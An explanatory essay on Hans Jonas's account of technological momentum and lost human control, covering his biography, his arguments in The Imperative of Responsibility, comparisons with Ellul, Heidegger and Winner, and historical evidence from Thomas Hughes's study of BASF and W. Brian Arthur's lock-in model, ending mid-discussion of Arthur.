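# Hans Jonas on Technological Momentum and the Loss of Human Control over Technology

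## Who was Hans Jonas, and what did he think technology had changed?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught for two decades in New York. He is known mainly for *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In it he argued that modern technology has given people power over the conditions of life on earth, a kind of power that no earlier moral teaching had to address. He also thought that technology had acquired momentum, meaning that a technical development, once under way, tends to continue and to narrow the later choices of the people who started it.

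### Life and works

Jonas came from a liberal Jewish family in Mönchengladbach, in the Rhineland. According to *Hans Jonas*, a short biography from The New School, the university where he later taught, he began studying philosophy at Freiburg in 1921 under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. He followed Heidegger to Marburg and took his doctorate there in 1928. His subject was Gnosticism, a group of religious movements of late antiquity whose followers believed the material world was an evil or alien place from which the soul must escape. At Marburg he also met the future political theorist Hannah Arendt, who became a lifelong friend.

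Jonas left Germany in 1933, the year the Nazis took power, and went first to England and then to Jerusalem. Wiese (2007), in *The Life and Thought of Hans Jonas*, prints a late poem in which Jonas recalls a vow never to return except as a soldier of a conquering army. He kept the vow, serving with the British army from 1940, for part of that time in its Jewish Brigade, and returning to Germany at the end of the war. There he learned that the Nazis had deported his mother to Lodz and then murdered her at Auschwitz. He fought again in Israel's war of 1948, moved to Canada the following year, and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 until he retired in 1976.

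Jonas turned to ethics late in his career. Wiese (2005), in the encyclopedia article *Jonas, Hans*, describes how his early work on Gnosticism led him there. Jonas came to believe that modern thought, including Heidegger's, had returned to something like the Gnostic outlook, in which human beings are alone in an indifferent universe. In response, he wrote a philosophy of biology, *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), in which human beings belong to a nature that has meaning in itself. His later ethics relies heavily on that book. If nothing in nature is worth caring about for its own sake, then power over nature raises only questions of prudence and of fairness between people, and Jonas wanted ethics to include more than these.

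Jonas first set out his view of technology in *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to a congress of religious scholars in Los Angeles in September 1972, which the journal *Social Research* printed in 1973. His 1979 article "Toward a Philosophy of Technology" dealt with how technology moves and what it produces. *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, which he published the same year at 76, presented his full ethical theory. The opening chapter of its English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, covers the same ground as the lecture. *Technik, Medizin und Ethik* (1985) turned to practical questions. According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, the book includes essays on experiments with human subjects, the definition of death, genetic engineering and the right to die, the earliest of them from 1969. Work of this sort first made his name in ethics in the United States.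 Suhrkamp's *On the 30th Anniversary of the Death of Hans Jonas* cites the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who counted him among the first philosophers in America to take medical ethics seriously.

In Germany, the 1979 book reached a wider public than philosophy usually does. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, says it sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, citing studies of its reception but giving no publisher's count. Helmut Schmidt, then federal chancellor, named it as his holiday reading. According to Theis, the book appealed to Germans because they were just becoming aware of ecological and nuclear dangers, and the environmental movement adopted it as a reference work. But its readers were selective, taking up the duty to future generations and to nature with much less interest in the metaphysics on which Jonas based it. Theis considers that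 metaphysics both the most distinctive and the most problematic part of the theory.

Academic philosophers were less receptive. Jonas had called for a new metaphysics when, as Chacón Aguirre notes, Jürgen Habermas and others were declaring metaphysics finished, and few scholars took him seriously. He still received public honours, including the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1987. In 1994, a year after his death, Germany wrote responsibility for future generations into its constitution. Chacón Aguirre thinks the clause echoes Jonas, which is plausible, but similar wording does not establish that the legislators had him in mind. A new 2020 edition of *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* has an afterword by Robert Habeck, then co-leader of the German Greens. English-speaking readers have paid the book less attention, as Wiese complained in 2007.

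### What older ethics took for granted

Jonas opened the 1972 lecture by claiming that earlier moralists, though they disagreed about nearly everything, had all shared three unstated assumptions. They assumed that the human condition is fixed, that what is good for human beings is therefore fairly easy to determine, and that human action, and with it responsibility, does not reach far.

His main example is a chorus from Sophocles' tragedy *Antigone*, written in the fifth century BC. The chorus marvels at man, who crosses the winter sea, wears away the earth with his ploughs, snares birds and fish, harnesses the horse and the bull, and has taught himself speech and how to live in a city. Jonas hears anxiety as well as awe in this praise, and he points out what the chorus assumes. The earth is deathless and unwearied, however often men plough it. The sea keeps producing fish however many they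 catch, and their ships do not foul it. Human skill can cure sickness but not death. People can make a small place for themselves in nature without harming the rest. The chorus also gives no hint that greater feats will follow.

In this picture, moral life takes place inside the clearing, which is the city. The chorus ends by saying that man's cleverness may drive him to good or to ill, and it judges which by whether he honours the laws of the land and the justice of the gods. Jonas says that men needed only cleverness in dealing with nature but needed morality in dealing with one another.

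From this he draws a description of earlier ethics. Dealing with the non-human world was morally neutral, with the exception of medicine. Moral questions arose between human beings, and human nature was not something to be remade. Above all, the good and evil of an act lay close to it in time and place. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concerns a neighbour who is alive now and within reach, and Jonas thinks Kant's command to treat other people always as ends as well as means also concerns people close at hand. People left long-term consequences to chance, fate or providence.

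Jonas thought that before modern technology, people needed only modest knowledge to act morally because their actions had a short reach. The short arm of human power, he wrote, "did not call for a long arm of predictive knowledge." Kant held that a person of ordinary intelligence can find out what duty requires without any science. Aristotle asked for more experience and judgement, but only about the situation at hand. Nobody blamed a person for the remote and unintended results of a well-meant and well-considered act.

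Jonas's historical argument is a little thin, because it rests on one choral ode and a handful of maxims that favour his case. He leaves out utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everybody it affects, which doesn't limit moral concern to neighbours or to the present generation. Jonas seems to have recognised the problem, since he gave a section of the book's first chapter to earlier "future-oriented" forms of ethics. He could still make the narrower claim that before the twentieth century hardly anyone had reason to ask whether human action might end human life on earth, because no action could have done so, and that earlier moral traditions could therefore leave the question unanswered.

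### What changed

Jonas thought the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still held between people who deal with each other day to day. But around that sphere a second one had grown, in which a whole society acts through its technology and the effects reach far beyond anyone its members will meet.

The most visible difference is scale. People did not realize they could injure nature as a whole until the damage began to show, and Jonas says the shock gave rise to the science of ecology. People thereby became responsible for the entire biosphere, simply because they have power over it. For Jonas, this responsibility goes beyond the ordinary prudence of not sawing off the branch we sit on, because those who will fall with the branch are all the people of the future, and their survival is more than a matter of self-interest for those now alive.

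Jonas also thought that the effects of modern technology may be irreversible. The ancients, as he describes them, counted on recovery, since a ploughed field can return to grass and a fallen city can be rebuilt. Effects on a planetary scale may allow no recovery, and then people could not learn from a mistake and try again.

To these he adds accumulation, on which most of his argument depends. The effects of technical acts add up and change the situation in which later people must act. Those people never face the circumstances of those who began, so past experience is a poor guide for them. The process may eventually use up the conditions on which it depends. Chacón Aguirre gives a fitting example from the climate debate. A passenger on a transatlantic flight breaks no law and means no harm, yet the flight adds to a warming that harms people the passenger will never meet, some of them not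 yet born. Neighbour ethics is very hard to apply here, because there is no malice and no single act makes a difference that anyone could point to.

Under such conditions, Jonas argues, knowledge becomes a duty, and people who act on that scale ought to know the consequences on the same scale. Nobody can, because the knowledge that lets people predict falls behind the knowledge that lets them act. He supports this mostly with the point about accumulation. If each step leads into a situation without precedent, there is no record from which to forecast. That is a good reason where effects build up slowly and over the whole planet. It is weaker for a device that engineers can test on a small scale and withdraw if it fails, and Jonas does not separate the two cases in the lecture. He concludes that ethics must now include admitting our ignorance, and that this admitted ignorance is itself a reason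 for restraint. He asks for a new humility because our power exceeds our ability to foresee and to judge, whereas the old humility came from having little power.

Judging a technology's effects is a separate problem from predicting them, as Jonas's most detailed examples show. These concern technology that people apply to themselves. If biologists learned to slow ageing and greatly lengthen life, births would have to fall to keep the population from growing without limit, so society would have more old people and fewer young ones. That much is easy to predict. Jonas suspects that the change would not be good on balance, because each new generation sees the world for the first time and brings to it something that no length of experience can replace, though he says he is raising the question, not settling it. Older moralists offer little help, because they took the human lifespan as given and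 asked only how people should bear it.

His other cases are similar. Using a drug or an implanted electrode to relieve a mental patient's distress is ordinary medicine, but the same means could also spare society the trouble of difficult people, or schools the trouble of inattentive pupils, and Jonas thinks it is easy to move from the first use to the others. Genetic engineering goes furthest, because the people doing it would be choosing what later human beings will be. Even a perfect forecast would not settle any of these choices. Someone would still have to say what a human being ought to be, and Jonas thought his contemporaries had lost confidence that there was anything to know about that.

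Jonas concluded that because the acts that matter are collective, the new duty to keep genuine human life possible in the future falls more on public policy than on private conduct.

### Where the power came from

Jonas traced both the power and the loss of confidence to the new science of the seventeenth century. In *The Meaning of the Scientific and Technological Revolution*, collected in his *Philosophical Essays* (1974), he argues that technology was implicit in this science from the start, even though the early astronomers had almost no practical aims and could not manipulate the stars. The new science conceived of nature as open to manipulation, and its method, the experiment, already consisted of manipulating things to learn about them. Galileo experimented to gain knowledge, but anyone who learns how a thing behaves when interfered with also learns how to use it. Jonas therefore sees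 modern technology as a delayed effect of a change in theory, and is surprised only that the delay was so long.

Jonas adds that a few philosophers saw the practical promise sooner than the scientists did. He does not name them in the essay, but the obvious candidate is the English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626), and *The Imperative of Responsibility* has a section on the "ominous side" of Bacon's ideal. The Baconian programme is the humane aim of using knowledge to master nature and improve human life. As Theis summarises Jonas, the worrying features of modern technology come from the programme's success, because successful techniques spread over the whole world and their effects accumulate for later generations.

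Jonas thought the same science also weakened people's means of controlling what it made possible. It described nature, and then human beings, as having no inherent purposes or values, so people still feel that some things are wrong but suspect that the feeling has no basis. "We need wisdom most when we believe in it least," he told his audience in Los Angeles. Science may not have done this alone, since many scientists hold firm moral views and see no conflict. But the diagnosis explains why Jonas, unlike most of his environmentalist readers, thought an ethics for technology would need a metaphysics.

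Jonas also thought that the people who continue the revolution had changed. By his test, an age is revolutionary if the old must ask their grandchildren to explain the present to them, and by that test the revolution has lasted for centuries. Copernicus, Galileo and Descartes freely chose to break with the accepted picture of the world. Their successors were born into the movement, and Jonas thought that it now carried them along and could continue without revolutionaries.

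## How, according to Jonas, does technology come to drive its makers?

Jonas thought that technology comes to drive its makers because ordinary motives, acting on a great many people at once, add up to a process that none of them controls. He worked on this explanation from 1959 into the 1980s. In *The Meaning of the Scientific and Technological Revolution* he called the successors of Copernicus, Galileo and Descartes the "appointed instruments" of the movement those three had begun, but he did not believe that technology, which consists of things people make and do, has a will of its own.

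Jonas never gave the whole explanation in one place, so the account below combines the 1972 lecture, the 1979 article "Toward a Philosophy of Technology" and *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In the article he separated the formal dynamics of technology, meaning how it moves as a collective enterprise whatever it produces, from its substantive content, the actual machines, materials and powers. His argument about momentum is mostly about formal dynamics, so if it holds, it should hold for fertiliser as well as for electronics.

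1. Modern technology is a continuing enterprise, in which each success opens up further work and no technique counts as final.
2. New techniques spread fast, because knowledge circulates and rivals cannot afford to do without them.
3. People find new purposes for the techniques they have, and some of these purposes turn into needs that only more technology can meet.
4. There is always more to discover, so the enterprise never runs out of next steps.
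5. Competition, war, growing population, shrinking resources and the upkeep of an artificial environment press people to take those steps, and the hope of a better life draws them on.
6. Success brings rewards and prestige, which strengthen the enterprise at the expense of other human pursuits.
7. Each step changes the conditions for the next choice, so people who were free to begin are less free to stop.
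8. The makers of technology therefore increasingly carry on a process whose direction none of them chose.

### Why the work never finishes

Jonas describes technology through most of history as something a people possessed, a stock of tools and methods that suited their aims. Craftsmen guarded their best methods, and improvements came rarely and mostly by accident. Once tools, methods and aims fitted one another, nobody planned to go further. Modern technology, by contrast, is an enterprise and a process. Lopes (2025), in *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas*, explains that for Jonas a new technique never brings a field to saturation, the point at which people have all they want from it. People treat each new technique as a step towards others, which bring new needs and goals.

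Jonas also thought that means and ends had come to form a circle. People look for a means to reach a goal, and having a powerful means then leads them to goals they never had before. For example, people first bought cars to reach places they already went to. Towns then spread out because residents could drive, and now many people in those towns cannot get to work or buy food without a car. This dependence brings further demands for roads, fuel and cleaner engines.

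Jonas holds that progress is part of how technology works, so people cannot have the technology without the progress. By progress he means only that a later technique does the same job more effectively than an earlier one. An atomic bomb is an advance on an arrow in this sense because it destroys more, whether or not anyone should welcome it.

The premise that there is always more to discover is more ambitious. Jonas supports it with an account of how science and technology feed each other. Scientists need better instruments to see further into nature, and engineers build them. Scientists then use these instruments to find things nobody expected, and engineers use the findings to make new devices, including the next instruments. So research keeps making new inventions possible. According to Lopes, Jonas described the result as early as his 1959 essay "The Practical Uses of Theory" as an automatism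 that feeds itself, includes scientific theory among its parts, and has no limit that people can see or impose.

It is hard to see how anyone could establish that discoveries will never run out. Jonas had about three centuries of modern science as evidence, and discoveries could still end after such a long run, or become too expensive to pursue. Some lines of development do end; the paper clip, for example, has barely changed in a hundred years. Jonas can accept this because his claim is about the technological enterprise as a whole, not each device. But even if discoveries never run out, it follows only that people can always go on, and they might still decide that what they have is enough.

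### Why people cannot simply decide that they have enough

Jonas argued that several pressures make it hard for technology's makers to stop. According to *Philosophy of Technology* (2009), a reader's notes on his 1979 article, he named competition, war, population growth, the coming exhaustion of natural resources, and technology itself.

Competition is the simplest case. A firm that declines a cheaper process loses customers to a firm that adopts it, and a government that gives up a weapon has to consider the threat from a neighbour that keeps one. Neither needs to want the technology for its own sake, and each might prefer that nobody had it. The pressure comes from other people, and technology is only the occasion for it. Jonas knew that such pressures could come from outside technology. Lopes notes that Jonas traced the industrial revolution to social and economic causes, including a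 growing population's demand on limited resources, and not to the new physics.

In the case of population, earlier technology helps to produce the pressure for more technology. In the fifth chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas distinguishes the economic success of the Baconian programme from its biological success, and he thought the programme's danger came from its success. Economic success means more goods for more people with less labour, and it increases what society takes from its surroundings. Biological success means more people survive.

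Together, the two trap people into developing more technology. Suppose better harvests and better medicine lower the death rate, and the population grows. People sought the larger harvest to live better, but now they need it to survive, and they cannot go back to the old yields without a famine. To feed the next generation, farmers must raise yields again with more fertiliser, water and fuel. This draws down reserves and wears out soil, so people need substitutes, which require new techniques. Everyone here acts decently, and it would be monstrous for a government to refuse to grow more food. Yet Jonas thought humanity could come to exploit the planet out of need, when earlier it could have chosen whether to do so for comfort. Drawing on the 1979 article, *The Philosophy of Eco-Politics* concludes that scientific and technological progress continually creates the problems it then solves.

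This seems to be the best part of the argument, because it explains a real compulsion without assuming that anyone is greedy or foolish. But it depends on birth rates. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, as families chose to have fewer children. The population is still rising, and nobody can feed more than eight billion people with the farming methods of 1900. So the dependence Jonas described remains, but the demand for food does not have to grow forever.

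In the 1972 lecture, Jonas says that the artificial environment people have built also compels them to keep inventing merely to manage it. A city of ten million needs water treatment, traffic control and a stable electricity supply. When it grows, the old methods of running it stop working, so some of what looks like progress is the work of keeping the city running.

Finally, Jonas mentions an attraction, which the *Philosophy of Technology* notes quote him as calling the "quasi-utopian vision of ever better life." It works differently from hunger or fear of a rival, because a person can decline a promised improvement without great hardship. Jonas groups it with the pressures because they all keep people moving in the same direction, but the promise of a better life should count for much less than the need to eat when we ask whether technology really compels anybody.

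### How success becomes a trap

Jonas thought these pressures were only part of the explanation, because most people took part willingly. In the 1972 lecture he tried to explain why, writing that "if nothing succeeds like success, nothing also entraps like success." He described a "positive feedback of functional necessity and reward." In engineering, positive feedback means that a system's output adds to its input, so the effect keeps growing. Society needs technical skill to run its artificial environment, so it trains and employs people who have that skill. Their success brings them rewards and pride, and it attracts more talent and money, which they use to extend the artificial environment. Society then needs more technical skill to run it.

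Jonas thought that technology crowds out other human pursuits by outshining them in prestige and depriving them of resources. In antiquity, he says, people practised a craft to meet a definite need and looked for the purpose of life elsewhere. Now they tend to see the advance of technology as humanity's vocation and to think of themselves mainly as makers, whose work prepares what they will be able to make next. This is a claim about society as a whole, so it can hold even if some individuals do not feel this way. If he is right, few people resist the compulsion to advance technology because they experience it as an achievement and are proud of it.

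The only evidence Jonas gives for this claim about motives is the reader's own sense of the age. The claim fits engineers and investors fairly well, but it fits the general public less well. The reception of his own book showed that a good part of the German public in the 1980s was ready to hear that technology had gone too far.

Jonas described an inherently "utopian" drift in modern technology. A utopia is an imagined society redesigned from top to bottom, and such designs were formerly thought exercises that people could enjoy and put aside. Jonas thought that modern technology brings about changes of that size as a by-product. The effects snowball until they affect the condition of nature across the planet, or the kind of creature that human beings are, although the people who started them intended nothing of the sort. He called this an "unwanted, built-in, automatic utopianism."

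Jonas's example of slowing ageing shows how this could happen. A researcher who finds a treatment for one disease of old age wants to help patients, as do the next researcher and the doctor who prescribes both treatments. None of them proposes a society with very few young people, and nobody votes for one, but they will have created one if enough such treatments succeed. Jonas says that the gap between everyday questions and ultimate ones is closing. Ordinary prudence is enough for choosing a treatment, but that choice now also shapes the future age structure of humanity, which takes wisdom to decide.

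Oliveira and Guimarães, in *A Dimensão Utópica da Técnica Moderna*, put more weight on ideals that people consciously held. They argue that technology's great scale and its mixture of good and harm come from the utopias of progress it rests on, which go back to the beginning of modern science, above all Bacon's and later the Marxist one. Jonas criticised both. Yet in the lecture he says that the drift occurs whether or not anyone plans the utopia. Unplanned drift is more troubling for anyone interested in control, because when the result comes from a million sensible decisions, there is no planner to argue with and no plan to vote against.

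This is also why Jonas worried more about technology's success than about accidents or abuse. In a 1982 essay, "Technology as a Subject for Ethics", he said that technology has a threatening side even when used for its most legitimate purposes. Lopes points to the preface of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where Jonas sets aside sudden nuclear war, which he thought a sound fear could avoid relatively easily, and turns to the slow, cumulative harm from peaceful uses. He was arguably too relaxed about nuclear war, given that he was writing during an arms race, but the contrast shows that he was looking for harm in technology that people welcomed.

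### Free to begin, less free to stop

In the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argues that developments people start for short-term ends tend to become independent of them, gathering a compulsive momentum and outrunning the wishes and plans of those who began them. People choose the first step freely but are bound at the later ones. He calls this a lesson of experience and uses it to argue that we should be most watchful at the beginning, when watching can still do some good. He did not examine the historical record he appeals to closely enough, but historians have since done so.

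An early choice can bind the people who made it, or people who had no say in it. A country that builds its housing around the car has spent its money and would have to spend a great deal more to undo the result. The children who grow up in those suburbs find that driving is already necessary. Jonas has both kinds of binding in mind, but the second matters more for his ethics.

Jonas says we are freest at the beginning. In the 1972 lecture, he also says that beginnings mostly look innocent because they are so small, and that our ability to predict lags behind our ability to act. So people have the most freedom when they know least about what they are starting, and they have lost much of it by the time they know enough. Jonas only partly faces this problem. A rule to be watchful at the start is sound, but it does not tell people which of the many innocent-looking beginnings to watch.

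In the fifth chapter, Jonas restates the whole development as three degrees of power. First-degree power is people's power over nature, which once seemed inexhaustible. Second-degree power is the power this first power gains over its users when they can no longer choose whether to keep using it. Third-degree power, which Jonas calls power over power, would be the ability to limit that compulsion. He thought it had to come from society, because no individual could have it.

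Food production illustrates the three degrees of power. Farmers who can double a harvest have first-degree power. Second-degree power appears when a larger population depends on the doubled harvest and nobody can safely return to the old one. A society would have third-degree power if it could limit its population and demands to what the soil can support before hunger or exhausted land forced it to. According to Lopes, Jonas thought Bacon had missed this paradox. Knowledge gave people power over nature, as Bacon expected, but they also became subject to that power.

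The term "second-degree power" can mislead, because a power normally belongs to somebody who can decide to use it, and nobody holds this one. Farmers, buyers, voters and ministers might all wish to avoid a result that none of them can avoid alone. It is more accurate to say that people have lost a power than that technology has gained one. Jonas sometimes obscures this in his wording, which is one reason readers have taken him for a fatalist.

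### Ellul, Heidegger and Winner on autonomous technology

Other writers of Jonas's generation also said that technology had escaped human control, and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) went furthest. *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980; first published in French in 1977) argues that technology is no longer merely the main influence on society and "has become a system." Ellul meant that its parts depend on one another so closely that it develops by its own logic, and moral or political intervention makes little difference. Wherever technicians can compare two methods, they take the more efficient one, so in his view nobody really chooses. Jonas's account is similar in outline, but it relies on familiar motives, such as fear of a rival, hunger and pride, and one can at least imagine changing the conditions in which they operate. Ellul expected less from politics because he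 thought politicians themselves had come to depend on technique. Still, he denied being a fatalist and said he was describing what would happen if people stopped resisting.

Heidegger, Jonas's former teacher, gave a different kind of account in his 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology". He argued that the essence of modern technology is a way in which things appear to us, which he called enframing. Under enframing, everything appears as stock to order and use. A river appears as a supply of water power, and people too begin to appear as supplies of labour. Lopes thinks that Jonas followed Heidegger in rejecting the view that technology is simply a tool and in going back to modern science's picture of nature. But Jonas objected to the idea that science and technology had advanced together. Until the nineteenth century, he said, craftsmen improved looms, ships, gunpowder and mines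 with little or no help from physicists, and the alliance came only with the industrial revolution. If momentum has causes that a historian can date, people may be able to act on some of them. Heidegger did not think human beings could master enframing by an effort of will, and he recommended reflection, while Jonas asked for public policy.

Jonas says little about particular organisations, and of the three, the American political theorist Langdon Winner is the most useful for filling that gap. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) studied the fear that technology is out of control as a theme in political thought, and tried to identify what in ordinary institutions could justify it. One of his answers is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. An agency that has built up staff and equipment for one great task does not dissolve itself when it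 finishes the task. Its managers look for a new mission of the right size, and they may try to persuade the public that the mission is needed. Jonas also says that means produce ends, but he tends to say it of "man" in general, so one cannot tell who does the adjusting or who gains from it. He was aware of this difficulty. Lopes reports his remark that it is an abstraction to say technology has made us more powerful, because humankind may have gained power while individual men became more subject to it.

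### If makers are instruments, whom can an ethics address?

The hardest objection to Jonas's account comes from his own words. He wanted people to take responsibility for technology, and people can be responsible only for what they could have done otherwise. If engineers, managers and ministers merely carry out what the process requires, it makes no sense to tell them their duty.

Those words often sound like technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *The Meaning of the Scientific and Technological Revolution*, Jonas describes an "irresistible compulsion" and says that what began in freedom now runs on like a second nature, "no less deterministic for being man-made." In the 1972 lecture he says of the new powers that their "exercise is given with their existence", so that having them means using them. His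 1959 remark about limits that people can neither see nor impose also sounds deterministic. A reader who had only these passages would conclude that Jonas's ethics came too late to be useful.

Jonas can also be read as saying that the compulsion is conditional, because it holds only given certain aims and certain behaviour by others, and that the way out is collective. Two rival firms might each prefer to leave a risky product alone but fear that the other will sell it. Whatever each firm expects its rival to do, it does better by going ahead. Each can truthfully say that it has no choice, but together they can hold back if they can reach an agreement and check that both are keeping it. An ethical demand addressed to one firm would require it to ruin itself for nothing, but one addressed to both, or to a government that can bind both, could be met.

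Much of what Jonas wrote fits this reading better. In the lecture, he says that we are "almost compelled to use" our new powers, which implies that the compulsion is not complete. He says that the artificial world generates a necessity "with which human freedom has to cope", so he assumes that this freedom still exists. He also addresses the new duty to public policy, which would be pointless if societies could not choose their policies.

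Lopes reports that in the 1979 article Jonas asks whether fate has become more tyrannical, and whether people have less room for spontaneous action and less capacity to decide. He then says that the political community must decide, rather than any individual. He compares this community to Hobbes's Leviathan, the artificial man made up of all the citizens, and to the large, sluggish horse that Socrates said needed a gadfly. Jonas finds that the main obstacle to better decisions is shortsightedness. People pursue short-range goals because distant harm looks small to them, as a distant object does. This weakness is serious, but knowledge and argument can help correct it.

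Two further pieces of evidence seem to me to count heavily against the determinist reading. According to the *Philosophy of Technology* notes, Jonas suggested that technology might have a better chance of stabilising under socialism, provided the socialism was worldwide. This makes sense only if the pressure depends on how societies are organised, and the proviso suggests that he saw rivalry between states as part of the cause. The Claremont Review of Books reviewer also quotes a line from the book, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Jonas would have had no reason to make such a prophecy if he believed that technology left people no alternative.

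Overall, the texts therefore support the conditional and collective reading, though some sentences do not. Jonas used the word "irresistible", which does not admit of degrees, and never took it back. The most charitable reading is that such passages describe how the process looks to a single person inside it. Lopes, using the political scientist Bruce Bimber's division of determinism into three versions, also concludes that Jonas was no strong determinist. Jonas does not hold the strictest version, on which past conditions and the laws of nature leave technology only one possible future. He is closer to the milder versions, on which people let efficiency replace debate about what they want, or start things whose effects they can neither foresee nor control.

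This reading preserves Jonas's ethics but weakens his theory. If rivalry and short-sightedness are the main causes, then much of what he calls the momentum of technology is a failure of people to act together, which could also happen over fishing grounds or tariffs. Only the dependence created by earlier techniques comes from technology as such. Rivals who trusted one another could stop competing over a product at once, but a population that lives on synthetic fertiliser would still need it after everyone agreed that it was a mistake. Jonas treats these two pressures as a single necessity, and his argument would have been stronger if he had kept them separate.

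Jonas also leaves it somewhat unclear whom his ethics is meant for. Governments make public policy, but they are rivals, and their voters are alive now and have immediate wants. The question of who could exercise power over power concerns institutions, and Jonas had less to say about institutions than about duty. According to Lopes, Jonas ends the 1979 article by putting his greatest hope in the spontaneity of human action, which upsets every prediction. New people keep being born and making new beginnings, and Jonas asks those now alive to leave them enough room to do so.

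## What evidence is there that technologies become hard to stop?

Jonas relied on general experience for his claim that people lose the freedom to stop a technology they have begun. Other scholars studied particular cases, or built models of how people adopt technologies, and identified several mechanisms that could cause this loss. Each mechanism is narrower than Jonas's account and works only under certain conditions.

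### From ammonia to synthetic petrol

The American historian Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) brought the term "technological momentum" into the history of technology with a 1969 article on high-pressure chemistry in Germany. He studied BASF, a firm that merged with others in 1925 to form the chemical giant I.G. Farben. Over about fifteen years, BASF's chemists and engineers used much the same equipment and skills to make three different products.

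The first product was ammonia, for fertiliser. Around 1900, chemists feared that farmers would use up the world's natural nitrates. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen to form ammonia if the gases are hot, under great pressure and in contact with a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. Carl Bosch of BASF then had to build steel vessels that could hold hot hydrogen at about 200 times atmospheric pressure. The first plant opened in 1913. During the First World War the army needed nitrogen compounds for explosives, so BASF built a second plant at Leuna, which opened in 1917.

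When the war ended, BASF had more of this equipment than its old markets required, and a staff with rare expertise. Hughes argued that the staff looked for new ways to use their equipment and skills. In 1923 they began making methanol, an alcohol used in industry, from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Next they turned to petrol. The Hanover chemist Friedrich Bergius had patented a way to make liquid fuel by treating coal with hydrogen under high pressure in 1913, according to BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*. He left several technical problems unsolved, which BASF remedied in 1925 and 1926, according to Stranges (1984) in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*. The first tank car of petrol made from coal left Leuna in 1927.

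Farben's synthetic petrol was far too expensive, because large new oilfields and the Depression had pushed down the price of natural oil. BASF's company history, *Who we are*, describes the fuel synthesis as "highly unprofitable." The government had already helped domestic producers in April 1930 by raising the duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 marks a tonne, according to *Germany's Energy Plan*. But Farben needed more help, and Nazi newspapers were attacking the programme. According to the Mazal Library's copy of the Nuremberg trial record, two Farben men, Bütefisch and Gattineau, visited Hitler in 1932, and he assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme. On 14 December 1933, with Hitler in power, the economics ministry guaranteed Farben a price and a volume of sales.

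Hughes thought that momentum helped to explain this agreement. By 1933 Farben employed many people whose careers depended on high-pressure hydrogenation, and it owned costly plant of little use for anything else. Even managers who rightly ignored past costs had some reason to go on, because the existing plant and trained staff made another hydrogenation project cheaper for Farben than a project of a different kind. Farben's technical commitment, originally made to grow food, thus gave it a reason to seek Hitler's help.

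A simpler explanation is that Germany wanted its own fuel. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, points out that the country had plenty of coal but little oil, and that German scientists set out at the end of the war to turn coal into oil. Having just lived through a naval blockade, Germany would have wanted domestic petrol whatever its chemists were good at. The two explanations are compatible, since the need for fuel explains why the state was willing to pay and momentum explains why Farben had something to sell. Still, *Germany's Energy Plan* concludes that the industry might have collapsed without its special relation to the Nazi government. Momentum led Farben's managers to ask for help, but it could not have kept the process going if the government had refused. This is also a single case with a striking outcome, so it cannot show how often firms in Farben's position carry on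 rather than close the plant.

Hughes went on to study a much larger system in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he found that social pulls and constraints shaped the outcome along with the technical possibilities. In a 1994 essay he placed momentum between technological determinism and social construction, the view that social groups decide what a technology becomes. He thought each view was right about a different stage. People can shape a system fairly easily while it is young and small. As it grows and gains equipment, specialists, suppliers, laws and customers, it comes to shape society more than society shapes it.

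The momentum Hughes describes varies with a system's age and size, and people can overcome it, just as a large enough push can turn a heavy moving body. Hughes wrote in 1987 that even mature systems do not become autonomous. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejected the picture of technology as a juggernaut dragging society behind it. The interviewer cites his finding that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. Hughes's evidence does not support a claim as strong as Jonas's "irresistible compulsion."

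### How an early lead becomes permanent

Hughes explained why a firm stays with a technology, and the economist W. Brian Arthur explained why a whole market might do so even if no firm is promoting it. Arthur wrote the first version of his model in 1983 at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, and published it in 1989.

The model depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway company if connecting lines use it too, because the company's trains can run on them. Increasing returns can also arise when makers learn from experience to build a better and cheaper product.

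Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, and users who arrive one at a time in random order, each choosing one for good. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. A user's payoff is a fixed amount that depends on taste, plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. If nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from choosing A | Payoff from choosing B |
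|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | a₁ + r × nA | b₁ + r × nB |
| User who prefers B | a₂ + s × nA | b₂ + s × nB |

Here a₁ is larger than b₁, b₂ is larger than a₂, and r and s are the bonuses per earlier adopter. A user who prefers B will still choose A if a₂ + s × nA is larger than b₂ + s × nB, that is, if A's lead, nA − nB, is larger than (b₂ − a₂) / s.

Suppose some users prefer technology A, while the others prefer technology B by 10 units. Each user also gains 2 units from every other person who adopts the same technology. A lead of 5 users for A is worth 10 units, so once A leads by more than 5, even those who prefer B choose A. Every new user then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, a state in which earlier adoption makes switching to an alternative not worthwhile, even if the alternative is better.

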